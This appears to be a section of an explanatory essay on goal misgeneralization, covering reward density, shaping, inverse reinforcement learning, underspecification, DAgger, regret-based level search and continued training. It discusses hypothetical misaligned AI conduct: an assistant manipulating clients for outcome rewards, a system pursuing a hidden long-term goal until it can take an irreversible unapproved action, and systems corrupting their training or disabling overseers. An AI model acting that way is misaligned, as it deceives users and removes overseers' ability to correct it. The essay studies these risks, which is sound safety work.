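| 0 | 64.94 | 67.32 | 81.90 |
| 1 | 57.82 | 69.46 | 77.16 |
| 2 | 57.26 | 57.54 | 63.60 |

Dense rewards alone did at least as well as sparse rewards alone, so this result isn't evidence that dense rewards harm generalization. But starting with sparse rewards helped. Agents given dense rewards from the beginning took more direct paths and explored less, so they may have learned less about the maze.

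The extra reward in this study is meant to leave the best policies unchanged. It uses a potential function, Φ, which is higher the closer the agent is to the goal. For moving from situation s₀ to s₁, the agent receives γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next move brings γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which counts γ times as much. Adding the two gives

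γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The terms for s₁ cancel. Over a long enough run every later term cancels or shrinks towards zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so the extra reward adds the same total to every policy and can't change which is best. (The maze paid its extra reward only near the goal, so the cancellation there may have been inexact.)

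Rewarding an agent at every step therefore need not rule out any policy that was optimal before. Such a reward can still greatly affect learning. When Park and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach randomly placed targets, it scored zero with sparse rewards and 64.23 with dense ones. In terms of the argument about consistent sets, the dense reward helped the agent find any good policy at all.

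*LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared training language models with a score from 1 to 10 and with written advice. In both cases, a language model assessed each response against a list of criteria. In the advice version, the assessing model turned its assessment into general guidance, such as using more concrete detail. A copy of the original model received this guidance and acted as a teacher. The model in training learned to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities without seeing the guidance.

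When an 8-billion-parameter model assessed its own responses, training on advice did better than training on scores in all five tests of open-ended writing and conversation, four of which came from outside the training collection. On AlpacaEval, one of the five, the success rate was 40.0% with advice, 37.3% with scores and 34.5% for the original model. The advice-trained model improved less on the training prompts than the score-trained model did, which suggests that training on scores had taught habits that helped only on those prompts. When a stronger model gave the feedback, however, scores did slightly better than advice on AlpacaEval.

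Results were more mixed on a separate test of following exact instructions. The original model's accuracy was 83.5%. Training on scores reduced it to 81.3%, while training on advice barely changed it, at 83.1%. But accuracy fell to 74.9% when the researchers replaced the teacher with the latest version of the trained model after each pass through the data. The advice was as rich as before, but the teacher no longer kept the model close to its original behaviour. Mixing in general prompts, with the original model as their teacher, brought accuracy back to 79.9%.

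A smaller model's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 64.6% when its teacher received the full critique instead of distilled advice. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 68.5%, when the teacher received one of ten stock pieces of advice, a choice that carries no more bits than a score from 1 to 10. Ye and colleagues attribute part of advice's advantage to how much information it carries, but these comparisons suggest that the stable teacher and the form of the advice matter at least as much as the amount of information for behaviour outside the training distribution.

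### Learning faster and learning a different goal

A system that gets better results in new conditions may have become more skilled at pursuing the same goal rather than learned a better one. When the robot arm misses an object after a change of camera angle, it has probably misjudged where the object is. Its success rate gives no evidence that it was competently pursuing something else. The instruction-following test has the same limitation, since a drop in accuracy could mean only that the model has forgotten how to do what it did before.

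Moving the coin in CoinRun measured the goal, because the direction the agent ran showed which goal its behaviour served. To test whether denser feedback improves the goal, researchers could train two agents on the same levels, giving only one correct feedback at every step, until both dodged monsters equally well. They would then move the coin and record where each agent went. Equal skill matters because the agent with denser feedback could otherwise reach the coin more often just because it survived longer, without having a better goal.

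None of the three experiments above measures this. Uesato and colleagues come somewhat closer, because they counted how often right answers came from faulty reasoning, which separates two ways of succeeding at the same task. But they did this on problems similar to the training problems. On the unfamiliar pre-algebra problems they counted only wrong final answers, so they could have missed a difference in how the models reasoned there.

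### What supervising the process can prevent

The broader safety case for process supervision doesn't depend on these measurements. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), from the research organization Ought, compares process supervision to the way engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before launch. They had never seen it unfold in space, but they understood its parts and the deployment plan. In the same way, people could break a large task into small ones they understand and train an AI system on each. This would provide feedback on work such as forecasting decades ahead, where the outcome comes too late to train on.

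Ought also expects step-by-step feedback to prevent systems from gaming outcome measures. Suppose an assistant slightly manipulates a client, nobody notices, and the project goes better as a result. Outcome feedback would reward the manipulation, and over many projects the assistant could become more manipulative. If an auditor instead judges each proposed action before anyone carries it out, and training never passes credit back from later results, the assistant isn't rewarded for the benefits of manipulating the client. It might still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, but that is a much narrower fault.

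This protects against rewarding the wrong behaviour, but goal misgeneralization can occur even when every reward is correct. A good auditor approves actions that she expects to help the project, so a system can better predict her approval if it can predict how the project will turn out. A system that aims at a particular long-term result could therefore propose the same actions in training as one that aims only to have its next step approved. Training would correct the system if it ever gave up approval for a later result. But it may have no reason to do so until it can secure that result through an action no auditor would approve, and if the action is irreversible, correcting the system afterwards won't undo it.

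Auditing single steps may still make such long-term goals less likely, because the reward no longer depends on results. That is a claim about inductive bias, and the experiments on mathematics don't test it.

The effect of step-by-step feedback also depends on how much hidden reasoning takes place between audits. If a system thinks for an hour and then proposes one action, the auditor's score for that action is outcome feedback on an hour of thinking. Ought acknowledges that neural networks always learn from outcomes to some extent. To address goals that go wrong inside the system, it proposes limiting the hidden computation and memory available to each part. A system that can do little unobserved thinking has less room to work out a harmful plan, but also less room to solve a hard problem in a way its designers hadn't thought of. An auditor who doesn't know the project as well as the system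 does may also reject its most useful proposals.

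## When dense feedback cannot tell two policies apart

Step-by-step marking catches the digit-cancelling trick because the trick includes a bad step in the written working. But an unintended policy may take exactly the same steps as the intended one throughout training. A marker then has nothing to object to, however many steps she marks. Her marks may provide thousands of bits of information about how well the system is doing without indicating which of the two policies it is following.

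Feedback carries distinguishing information about two candidate policies if its probability depends on which one the designers want. For example, a mark on running past a coin carries distinguishing information because the move will probably get a bad mark if the designers want "go to the coin", but probably won't if they want "go right".

### Why the number of marks can be irrelevant

Call the two candidates A and B, and suppose that two conditions hold:

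1. A and B choose the same action in every situation where the trainer gives feedback.
2. The feedback depends only on the situation and the action, judged against what the intended policy would do there.

Take any mark m for an action in one of these situations. The intended policy would do the same thing there whether it is A or B, so the mark is equally likely either way: P(m | A) = P(m | B). Bayes' rule gives the effect of n marks on the odds between the two candidates:

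odds after = odds before × P(m₁ | A)/P(m₁ | B) × … × P(mₙ | A)/P(mₙ | B).

Every fraction equals 1, so the odds don't change and the marks give no information about whether A or B is the intended policy. This holds for any n, even if the marks are noisy or earlier marks influence what the system tries next, as long as the system stays in situations where A and B agree. A written critique that discusses only the current action counts as one long mark. A critique that also mentions what to do about a coin somewhere else breaks the second condition.

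Suppose an observer of CoinRun training initially thinks "go right" is ten times as likely as "go to the coin" to be the intended policy, perhaps because it is simpler. The trainer scores every step of 1,000 levels, each 50 steps long, with the coin always at the right-hand end. Both policies would earn the same scores, so after 50,000 of them the odds are still 10 to 1 in favour of "go right".

The trainer then places the coin to the agent's left in one more level and marks a single move there, with a 1% chance of marking it wrongly. The agent moves left, and the trainer marks the move as good. The probability of that mark is 0.99 if she wants the agent to get the coin and 0.01 if she wants it to go right. The odds in favor of "go right" were 10 to 1, and they become 10 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.99, or 10 to 99. This raises the probability that "go to the coin" is the intended policy from about 9%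 to about 91%. Before this mark, the observer was already fairly confident, so settling the question required only 0.44 bits on average. A single mark in the new level supplies about 0.39 bits of that on average, whereas the 50,000 earlier marks supplied none.

This calculation assumes ideal inference. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, doesn't track a list of candidates and their odds, so one informative level in a thousand could have almost no effect on it. When Koch and colleagues placed coins at random in 2% of levels, their agent ran past the coin about a third as often as before, although an ideal observer would have needed only a level or two to tell the two policies apart.

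A trained system can develop fairly consistent preferences that its feedback didn't determine. Brown and Young tested more than 100 of their maze agents on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. Every move in training had earned a reward or a small penalty, but none of these rewards concerned a choice between, say, a green ring and a black cross. The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

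The number of rewards in a level is also absent from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' formal conditions, which depend on the fraction of levels that are distinguishing. Suppose that this fraction is tiny in training but is β after deployment, and that on each distinguishing level some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than C of the true reward. Training can then accept a policy that loses more than βC on average after deployment. If β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the loss is more than 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving feedback at every step of the training levels wouldn't lower this figure unless it changed which policies were optimal there.

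### Marks on mistakes

The first condition in the proof requires A and B to agree wherever the trainer gives feedback, including situations that the system reaches only by mistake. Suppose a clumsy agent jumps over the coin and lands between it and the wall. An agent following "go to the coin" would now turn back, while one following "go right" would not. Grading the next move therefore distinguishes the two policies, although a skilled agent following either of them would never have landed there. A pass-or-fail score for the episode might also reflect that move, but only in combination with everything else the agent did.

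Marks can also distinguish two goals by showing how bad a mistake was, in which case the second condition fails. In the flight-booking example, Alice's chosen flight scored highest each time under both the true and the learned weights. But the two flights she rejected in her first booking score −12 and −13 under the true weights and 1 and 3 under the learned weights, which reverses their order. Asking Alice to rank the rejected flights would have exposed the error without any new booking, so the hopeful argument for denser feedback holds in this case.

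In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result about learning from an expert's behaviour. An expert who sometimes errs reveals more about the reward than one who always acts optimally, as long as serious errors are less frequent than minor ones, because the frequency of each error then shows how much worse it is than the best action.

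How much a developer can gain from an agent's mistakes is unclear. Mistakes become rare as the agent gets better at the task, and they help only if they lead to situations where the two policies would act differently. A clumsy CoinRun agent may end up on the wrong side of the coin, but its mistakes can't move the coin to the middle of a level.

### Rewards that speed up learning and exclude nothing

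Some dense rewards, like the potential-based one that Park and colleagues used in their maze, leave the set of optimal policies unchanged by design. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to build them for any environment. When the agent moves from situation s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The designer can choose any potential function Φ that is zero once the episode ends. In CoinRun, for example, Φ could be minus the number of steps to the coin. Because the terms cancel along a path, the extra rewards from any situation s onwards add up to −Φ(s), whatever the agent does.

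Suppose the agent is three steps from the coin, so that Φ(s) is −3, and its two possible actions would earn 10 and 8 in the long run. With the extra reward they earn 13 and 11, so the first action is still better by 2. The difference between actions stays the same in every situation, so exactly the same policies are optimal with the extra reward as without it. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, a "go right" policy also collects the extra reward, because each step to the right brings the agent closer to the coin. The agent would probably learn the level much sooner, but it would have no more reason to learn about the coin.

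Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that such rewards have only the same effect as changing the starting estimates of an agent that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. The proof compares two of these agents. One receives the extra rewards at every step. The other receives none, but each of its starting estimates is the first agent's starting estimate plus the potential of that situation. If the two have the same experiences, they make the same updates throughout learning.

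Most dense rewards don't come with this guarantee. Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any other kind of reward for moving between situations can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known bugs to such rewards. For example, if a simulated cyclist is rewarded for riding towards a destination but not penalised for riding away from it, the best policy may be to ride in circles. With a potential function, the cyclist would lose the reward it had gained for approaching the destination when it rode away again.

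According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards that can change which policy is best. These rewards can rule out policies that a sparse reward would allow, but they may also rule out the intended policy, in which case the feedback is incorrect. They are useful when they break ties left by the original reward in favour of the intended policy, which requires the designer to know something about that policy that the original reward left out.

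### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Researchers have studied a version of the same difficulty in more detail in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two kinds of uncertainty about the reward. The first is between reward functions that differ only in their units or baseline, as when one is double the other or adds 1 everywhere. These lead to the same choices in every environment, so confusing them does no harm. The second is between reward functions that lead to the same choices in the observed environment but different choices elsewhere.

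In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square, x, from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, offers a smaller reward, which the agent collects whenever y lies on one of the shortest paths. Both explanations fit the agent's choice in every square of the grid. The learner can tell which is right by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In another, the agent heads for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

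A few environments can be enough if the learner can design them freely. Amin and Singh's method first lets the agent choose in each situation whether to stay or move to another, which identifies the best and worst situations by elimination. It then lets the agent choose between staying in a situation and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which the agent is indifferent show how much it values staying. Since one environment can contain many such choices, about 20 environments would be enough to estimate the values of 100 situations to within 1% of the full range.

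In a more realistic test, the learner could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner's best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square, even when it saw the agent's choice in all 100 squares, which is about as dense as information about behaviour in one maze can be. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible was an effective way to identify the reward.

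Some feedback carries more information than a record of good behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of feedback leave undetermined, even with unlimited data. If a learner is given the exact total reward for every episode that can occur in training, it still can't fully determine the reward function. The function could include potential-based terms that add nothing to an episode's total, and it could assign any value to moves that never occur in those episodes.

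Comparing fragments of episodes, down to single moves, removes the first freedom (adding potential-based terms to the reward) if the pattern of noise in the comparisons reveals how strong each preference is. But this freedom was harmless, because potential-based terms don't change which policies are optimal in any environment. The second freedom (the choice of reward for moves that don't occur in training) can cause trouble when the situations change, and it stays the same if the comparisons cover only moves that occur in training. The theorem also allows comparisons that start from situations no training episode reaches, such as a level with the coin moved. These comparisons narrow the second freedom by adding situations.

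More detailed feedback can sometimes help in new situations. Suppose a jump lands on either of two ledges with equal probability, and each landing is worth 1. A learner that sees only which actions an expert prefers can't rule out that one ledge is worth 101 and the other −99, because the average is still 1. If the jump always reaches the first ledge in a new environment, the two reward functions can lead to very different choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the learner's evidence depends only on such averages, the reward it learns can be almost arbitrary wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions. Scoring each landing separately would distinguish the two functions, but only because both landings occur in training. The value of a third ledge that the jump never reached would be as uncertain as before.

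Skalse and colleagues stress that much of this ambiguity doesn't matter if the agent stays in the same environment, where most reward functions that fit the data lead to equally good policies. They suggest reducing the ambiguity by combining data from several environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise treats multiple tasks as the way to resolve it, and notes that most earlier work aimed only to reproduce good behaviour in environments already observed.

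### When every example has a label

Classification is a hard case for the hopeful argument that the density of feedback is what matters, because its feedback is already about as dense as it can be. Each training example comes with the correct answer, so no single score has to cover many decisions. If the argument were right, classifiers trained on the same labels should behave alike on unfamiliar examples.

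The best-known evidence that models trained alike can generalize differently comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and trained it further 100 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same labelled examples and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the small final part of the network. On new examples of the same kind, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

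McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on examples designed to catch reliance on shortcuts, such as assuming that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. This shortcut fails on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels had not determined how much a model should rely on word order, and chance differences between the runs affected the result.

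On another kind of pair, in which the first sentence was passive, no run scored above 4%. All 100 runs had learned much the same wrong rule for these pairs. Agreement between runs therefore does not guarantee that the feedback singled out the right policy, since the runs also share an inductive bias.

McCoy and colleagues think that training could have reached many equally good solutions and that small differences determined which one each run reached. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that fits this explanation. The runs that handled the diagnostic sentences and the runs that used the shortcut had settled in separate basins, which are regions of parameter settings with low training error and higher error between them. As remedies, McCoy and colleagues propose stronger inductive biases or training sets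 that cover more sentence structures, neither of which involves more feedback per example.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that the problem was widespread, and found it in models for images, medical diagnosis and language. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal little besides that difference. For example, the rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. Yet about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with under 5% in the second. Counting cases every hour instead of every day would give a more precise growth rate, but would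 barely help to tell the two epidemics apart until they started to slow down.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random numbers. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The variation between runs is informative because all the copies should have failed in the same way if the training data had simply favoured a bad rule. But the variation was much smaller on some other tests, such as photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

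Training runs don't always diverge much. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs that trained language models of five sizes from scratch, and found mostly consistent performance, with a few outliers. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the models follow the same rule, and the comparison wasn't designed around two rules that both fit the training data.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did design their experiment that way. They trained 270 small networks to label strings of brackets as true or false. Under one rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other rule also requires the brackets to nest properly, so that none closes before it opens. The two rules gave the same answer on every one of a million labelled training examples, so the labels carried no information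 that could distinguish them, as in the coin calculation.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order, such as one that begins with a closing bracket. Most networks fell into two groups, one for each rule. Architecture, training settings and chance all strongly influenced which rule a network followed.

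A third, smaller group judged these strings by their first bracket alone. This is surprising because that rule gives the wrong answer for half of the false training examples, so a network that used it on them could not have reached 99%. These networks had apparently learned to suppress the rule on familiar strings but still applied it to unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from an early stage of training. If so, a system can retain a bad rule even after feedback has stopped it from acting on that rule in training.

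A study of speech recognition shows a similar pattern with more realistic data than bracket strings. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech model six times on the same 460 hours of clear, fully transcribed recordings. On new recordings from the same collection, the six runs' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On recordings from a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the first collection had the highest on the second.

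Ginjala and colleagues were mainly interested in the gap in error rates between demographic groups, which also varied from run to run. Going through the same transcripts three times instead of once didn't reduce this variation, and increased it by a factor of 1.20 on the main measure. Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced it on most measures. This increased both the amount and the variety of the data, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But going from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings had increased the variation, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from the amount of data alone.

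## Varying the training situations instead of the feedback

Coverage is how many of the situations that matter later appear in training. A trainer can improve it by adding situations, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in other places, even if the agent still gets a single reward at the end of each level. Denser feedback adds signals within the situations that training already includes, so marking all 50 steps of a CoinRun level adds no new coin positions.

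Suppose two goals call for different behaviour on a fraction α of the training levels, and feedback on one of those levels carries b bits about which goal the designers intend. A randomly chosen level then supplies αb bits on average. Denser feedback can raise b to at most 1 bit, which is enough to decide between two goals. If α is 0.001 and b is 0.5, the densest possible feedback would double the average information per level, while raising α to 0.02 would multiply it by 20. Density matters more when there are many candidate goals, because b can then be much larger. But if α is zero, even the densest feedback gives no information about which goal is intended.

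### Monster Gridworld

Shah and colleagues built an environment in which longer training episodes improve coverage. In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple gives a reward of +1, and each collision with a monster gives −1 unless the agent is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

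Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps. In the 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters. The agents trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, so they collected fewer apples. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

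All the agents trained for at least 3 billion steps, or at least 120 million episodes for those with the shortest episodes. In every version, rewards arrived as soon as the agent got an apple or had a collision, so longer episodes didn't give denser feedback on each step. They added a kind of situation that the short episodes rarely reached, a grid without monsters.

Shah and colleagues point out that even the short episodes contained enough information to distinguish the two goals, because the agents earned reward for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in those episodes, so training put little pressure on it to change. The short episodes still distinguished the goals slightly better than the original CoinRun training, in which the two goals always coincided. The agents' behaviour was correspondingly less extreme than the CoinRun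 agent's, since they collected some apples, though fewer than they should have.

### Searching for levels with high regret

Longer episodes were enough in Monster Gridworld because the missing situation arose by itself. Usually someone has to find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a search based on regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result on a level:

G(π; θ) = V\*(θ) − V(π; θ).

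Here V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π on level θ, and V\*(θ) is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve there. Ordinary training aims to maximize the policy's average reward across levels, while minimax regret training aims to minimize its largest regret on any level.

Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 1,000, and an agent that always runs right loses the full reward of 1 on that level. Ordinary training may accept this agent because its average loss is only 0.001, but minimax regret training rejects it because its largest regret on any level is 1.

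Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this protects against any change in the mix of levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the largest regret can be as low as zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels after deployment. The designers don't need to know what the wrong goal might be. But the guarantee covers only levels that the search can reach, and it weakens if the search misses the worst one.

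In practice, a second program called the adversary picks the levels. The experiments used two adversaries. The simpler one stored levels on which the agent's regret seemed high and trained the agent on them repeatedly. The more advanced one also made small edits to the stored levels. The agent was a simulated mouse in a maze, and in one task it had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner.

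With ordinary training, the mouse ignored cheese outside the corner until about 10% of training levels had cheese outside the corner, whereas 2% was enough in CoinRun. Both adversaries lowered this threshold to 1% or less. When the researchers also gave the editing adversary the exact regret on each level, it prevented goal misgeneralization in all three tasks, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When no training levels distinguished them, it succeeded only if its edits could create such levels. The researchers did not make the reward denser in any of these experiments.

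Nobody knows the exact regret outside a small maze, so the researchers also tried estimating it by comparing the agent's current score on a level with its best score there so far. This worked badly in a maze with keys and chests, where the distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. The agent seldom did well on these levels by chance, so its best score stayed low and the estimated regret was small. The editing adversary then did worse than ordinary training.

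### Comparing candidate goals

Another way to find informative situations is to learn several goals that fit the training feedback and look for a case where they disagree. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun, deriving two candidate reward functions from unrewarded footage of new levels. Their method illustrated each candidate with a picture of a high-scoring situation, so a person only had to choose between the pictures.

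That choice provided at most one bit of information, but it distinguished between the two goals that were both consistent with the earlier rewards. Success still depended on the right goal being among the candidates.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) applies the same approach to classification. It trains a small set of different classifiers that all fit the labelled examples, then uses a little extra information to choose one. In one test, every labelled waterbird appeared against water, so the labels could not show whether the classifier should use the bird or the background. The method also used unlabelled pictures in which the bird and background didn't always go together. In both studies, the new situations were useful before anyone gave feedback on them, because they showed where the candidates disagreed.

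The number of new situations needed can be small. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing an agent in two suitably different environments is typically enough to identify its reward function. Amin and Singh choose mazes one at a time, each to rule out as many reward functions as possible. They prove that what about 46 mazes chosen this way rule out falls short of what the best set of 10 would rule out by at most 1% of the original range of possibilities. But these results assume ideal inference from a known kind of agent, and a neural network in training may need many more examples.

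A system could also keep all the candidate policies and ask a person whenever the policies disagree. Shah and colleagues warn that requiring unanimity may make the system too cautious. In a sufficiently unfamiliar situation, almost any action will conflict with some policy that fits the training data.

### Feedback where the learner goes wrong

In ordinary imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's action at every step. The feedback is dense, but it covers only situations the expert gets into. A program trained to copy a careful driver may get no examples of steering back from the edge of the road.

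Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, work out how much harm this can do. If a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. This is because the program has T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and a mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it may keep making mistakes for up to T steps. If T is 100 and ε is 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 10.

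Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the program learns to copy the expert.
2. The program performs the task, and the expert records the right action for each situation the program reaches.
3. The program trains again on all the examples collected so far, then returns to step 2.

If a program errs with probability ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly and u is 3, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.3. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, which brings the limit back to 10. The expert gives one correct action per step in both methods, so the improvement comes from better coverage of situations,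 not denser feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) adapts the method to language models, where it can use much richer feedback. As in the advice experiment by Ye and colleagues, the model learns to match the token probabilities of a copy that has seen extra feedback, here an error log or a correct solution. It does so at each point in its own attempt at a problem. Training also adjusts the probabilities of earlier tokens that led to later disagreements with the copy. The model therefore gets dense feedback on the situations its own choices create.

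One of their experiments comes close to separating the two factors. It used 738 mathematics problems too hard for the models to solve, and tested the trained models on other collections.

| Training method | Feedback | Whose solutions the model trained on | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | Right or wrong | Its own | Same as before training |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Every token | Supplied solutions | Mostly worse than before |
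| Distributional DAgger | Every token | Its own | Best in most tests |

Outcome feedback taught the models nothing because every attempt failed. Fine-tuning gave dense feedback, but on supplied solutions rather than the models' own attempts, and Agrawal and colleagues attribute its poor results to overfitting. With the larger of two models, two earlier methods that also graded every token of the model's own attempts were competitive with the new one. This suggests that combining dense feedback with the model's own attempts matters more than the details of the algorithm. The comparison is imperfect because supplied solutions can also differ from a model's own in style. It also measures mathematical skill, not which goal a model has learned.

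Density and coverage could still complement each other in a similar way when the agent has learned the wrong goal. If a trainer moves the coin and the agent runs past it, a final score of zero could mean that the agent ignored the coin or that a monster caught it. Marking the move where the agent passed the coin would show what went wrong. DAgger by itself wouldn't supply a level with the coin moved, though, because it collects only situations that the learner can reach in the environments it is given.

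### Giving feedback during deployment

Developers could also keep giving feedback after deployment, so that training would cover new situations as they arose. If a scheduling assistant started booking restaurants during a pandemic, its users would object and it would learn to offer video calls.

The difficulty is that the system acts in the new situation before it receives feedback on it. Shah and colleagues demonstrate this with Tree Gridworld, the environment of the tree-chopping agent described earlier. It starts with ten trees and never resets, and the agent earns +1 for each tree it chops. New trees appear more slowly as fewer remain. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees left, 22% with five and 9% with one, but only one in a million with none.

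At first the agent moved randomly and rarely chopped trees. As it improved, its reward rose, and its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". It then cut down all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the environment and got almost no reward for a long time. After the trees grew back, it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer remained. The corrective feedback came only after the trees were gone, which was too late in the version where they couldn't grow back.

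Denser feedback might have helped here. A trainer who understood how trees regrow could have marked individual chops as bad when the number of trees first fell to five, early enough to correct the behavior. That would work because the decline was gradual and the trainer could foresee where it led. It wouldn't help if a single action did all the damage.

In *low stakes alignment*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when continued training would be enough. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to roughly ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. If each decision can cost at most $1 and retraining lags by 100 decisions, the limit is about $100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 cents per decision. Over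 100 million decisions, it falls to 1 cent per decision. But if one decision could cost $1 billion, the limit would be far too high to offer any protection.

The guarantee has been proved only for a class of simple learning problems that excludes neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. It also requires correct feedback on the decisions, and a system that can't quickly corrupt its own training or take resources out of human control. Continued feedback is therefore a reasonable plan for an assistant that proposes meeting times, because a bad proposal does little harm and the user can easily reject it, but a poor plan for a system that could disable the people or computers that correct it. Christiano notes that even when each decision is small, things could deteriorate over thousands of steps that people don't understand.

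Retraining may also leave part of the old goal in place. Brown and Young trained 96 of their maze agents to fetch one object and then another. The agents' preferences for the first object's colour and shape persisted after the second stage, even when the second object had neither. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and the second object's new feature less, than they otherwise would have. However, the second-stage mazes contained only the second object, so the rewards never discouraged a preference for the first. Training that offered both objects and rewarded only the second would be a fairer test of whether retraining can correct the old goal.

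### Situations that training leaves out

Designers can improve coverage before deployment only if they foresee what will vary. Shah and colleagues observe that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and a system's goal may come to depend on any of them. Thirty such features with two possible values each have more than a billion combinations. Training may not need to include most of these, since an agent trained with coins in the right-hand fifth of CoinRun levels learned to fetch coins anywhere. But designers still have to realize that the coin's position is one of the features they need to vary.

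Language models can help with this. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 examples of an agent finding cheese near the upper right corner of a maze and asked how the agent's training might fail. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the examples didn't distinguish the cheese from its location. This result is encouraging, but the prompt explained the general problem, and the maze was a published example that may have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 also suggested other possible flaws, which the researchers didn't pursue, so the result doesn't show how many of its warnings were worth acting on.

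The second half of their experiment shows why foresight alone isn't enough. They recorded the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 choose between pairs of attempts, and trained a reward model on its choices. The agent then resumed training on the original mazes with this new reward. It generalized better in seven versions of the task, all of which varied the position of the cheese at least a little during training. When the cheese was always in the corner, the new reward made no difference. The reward model had been trained on varied mazes, but the agent never visited a maze where going to the corner would have earned less reward than going to the cheese.

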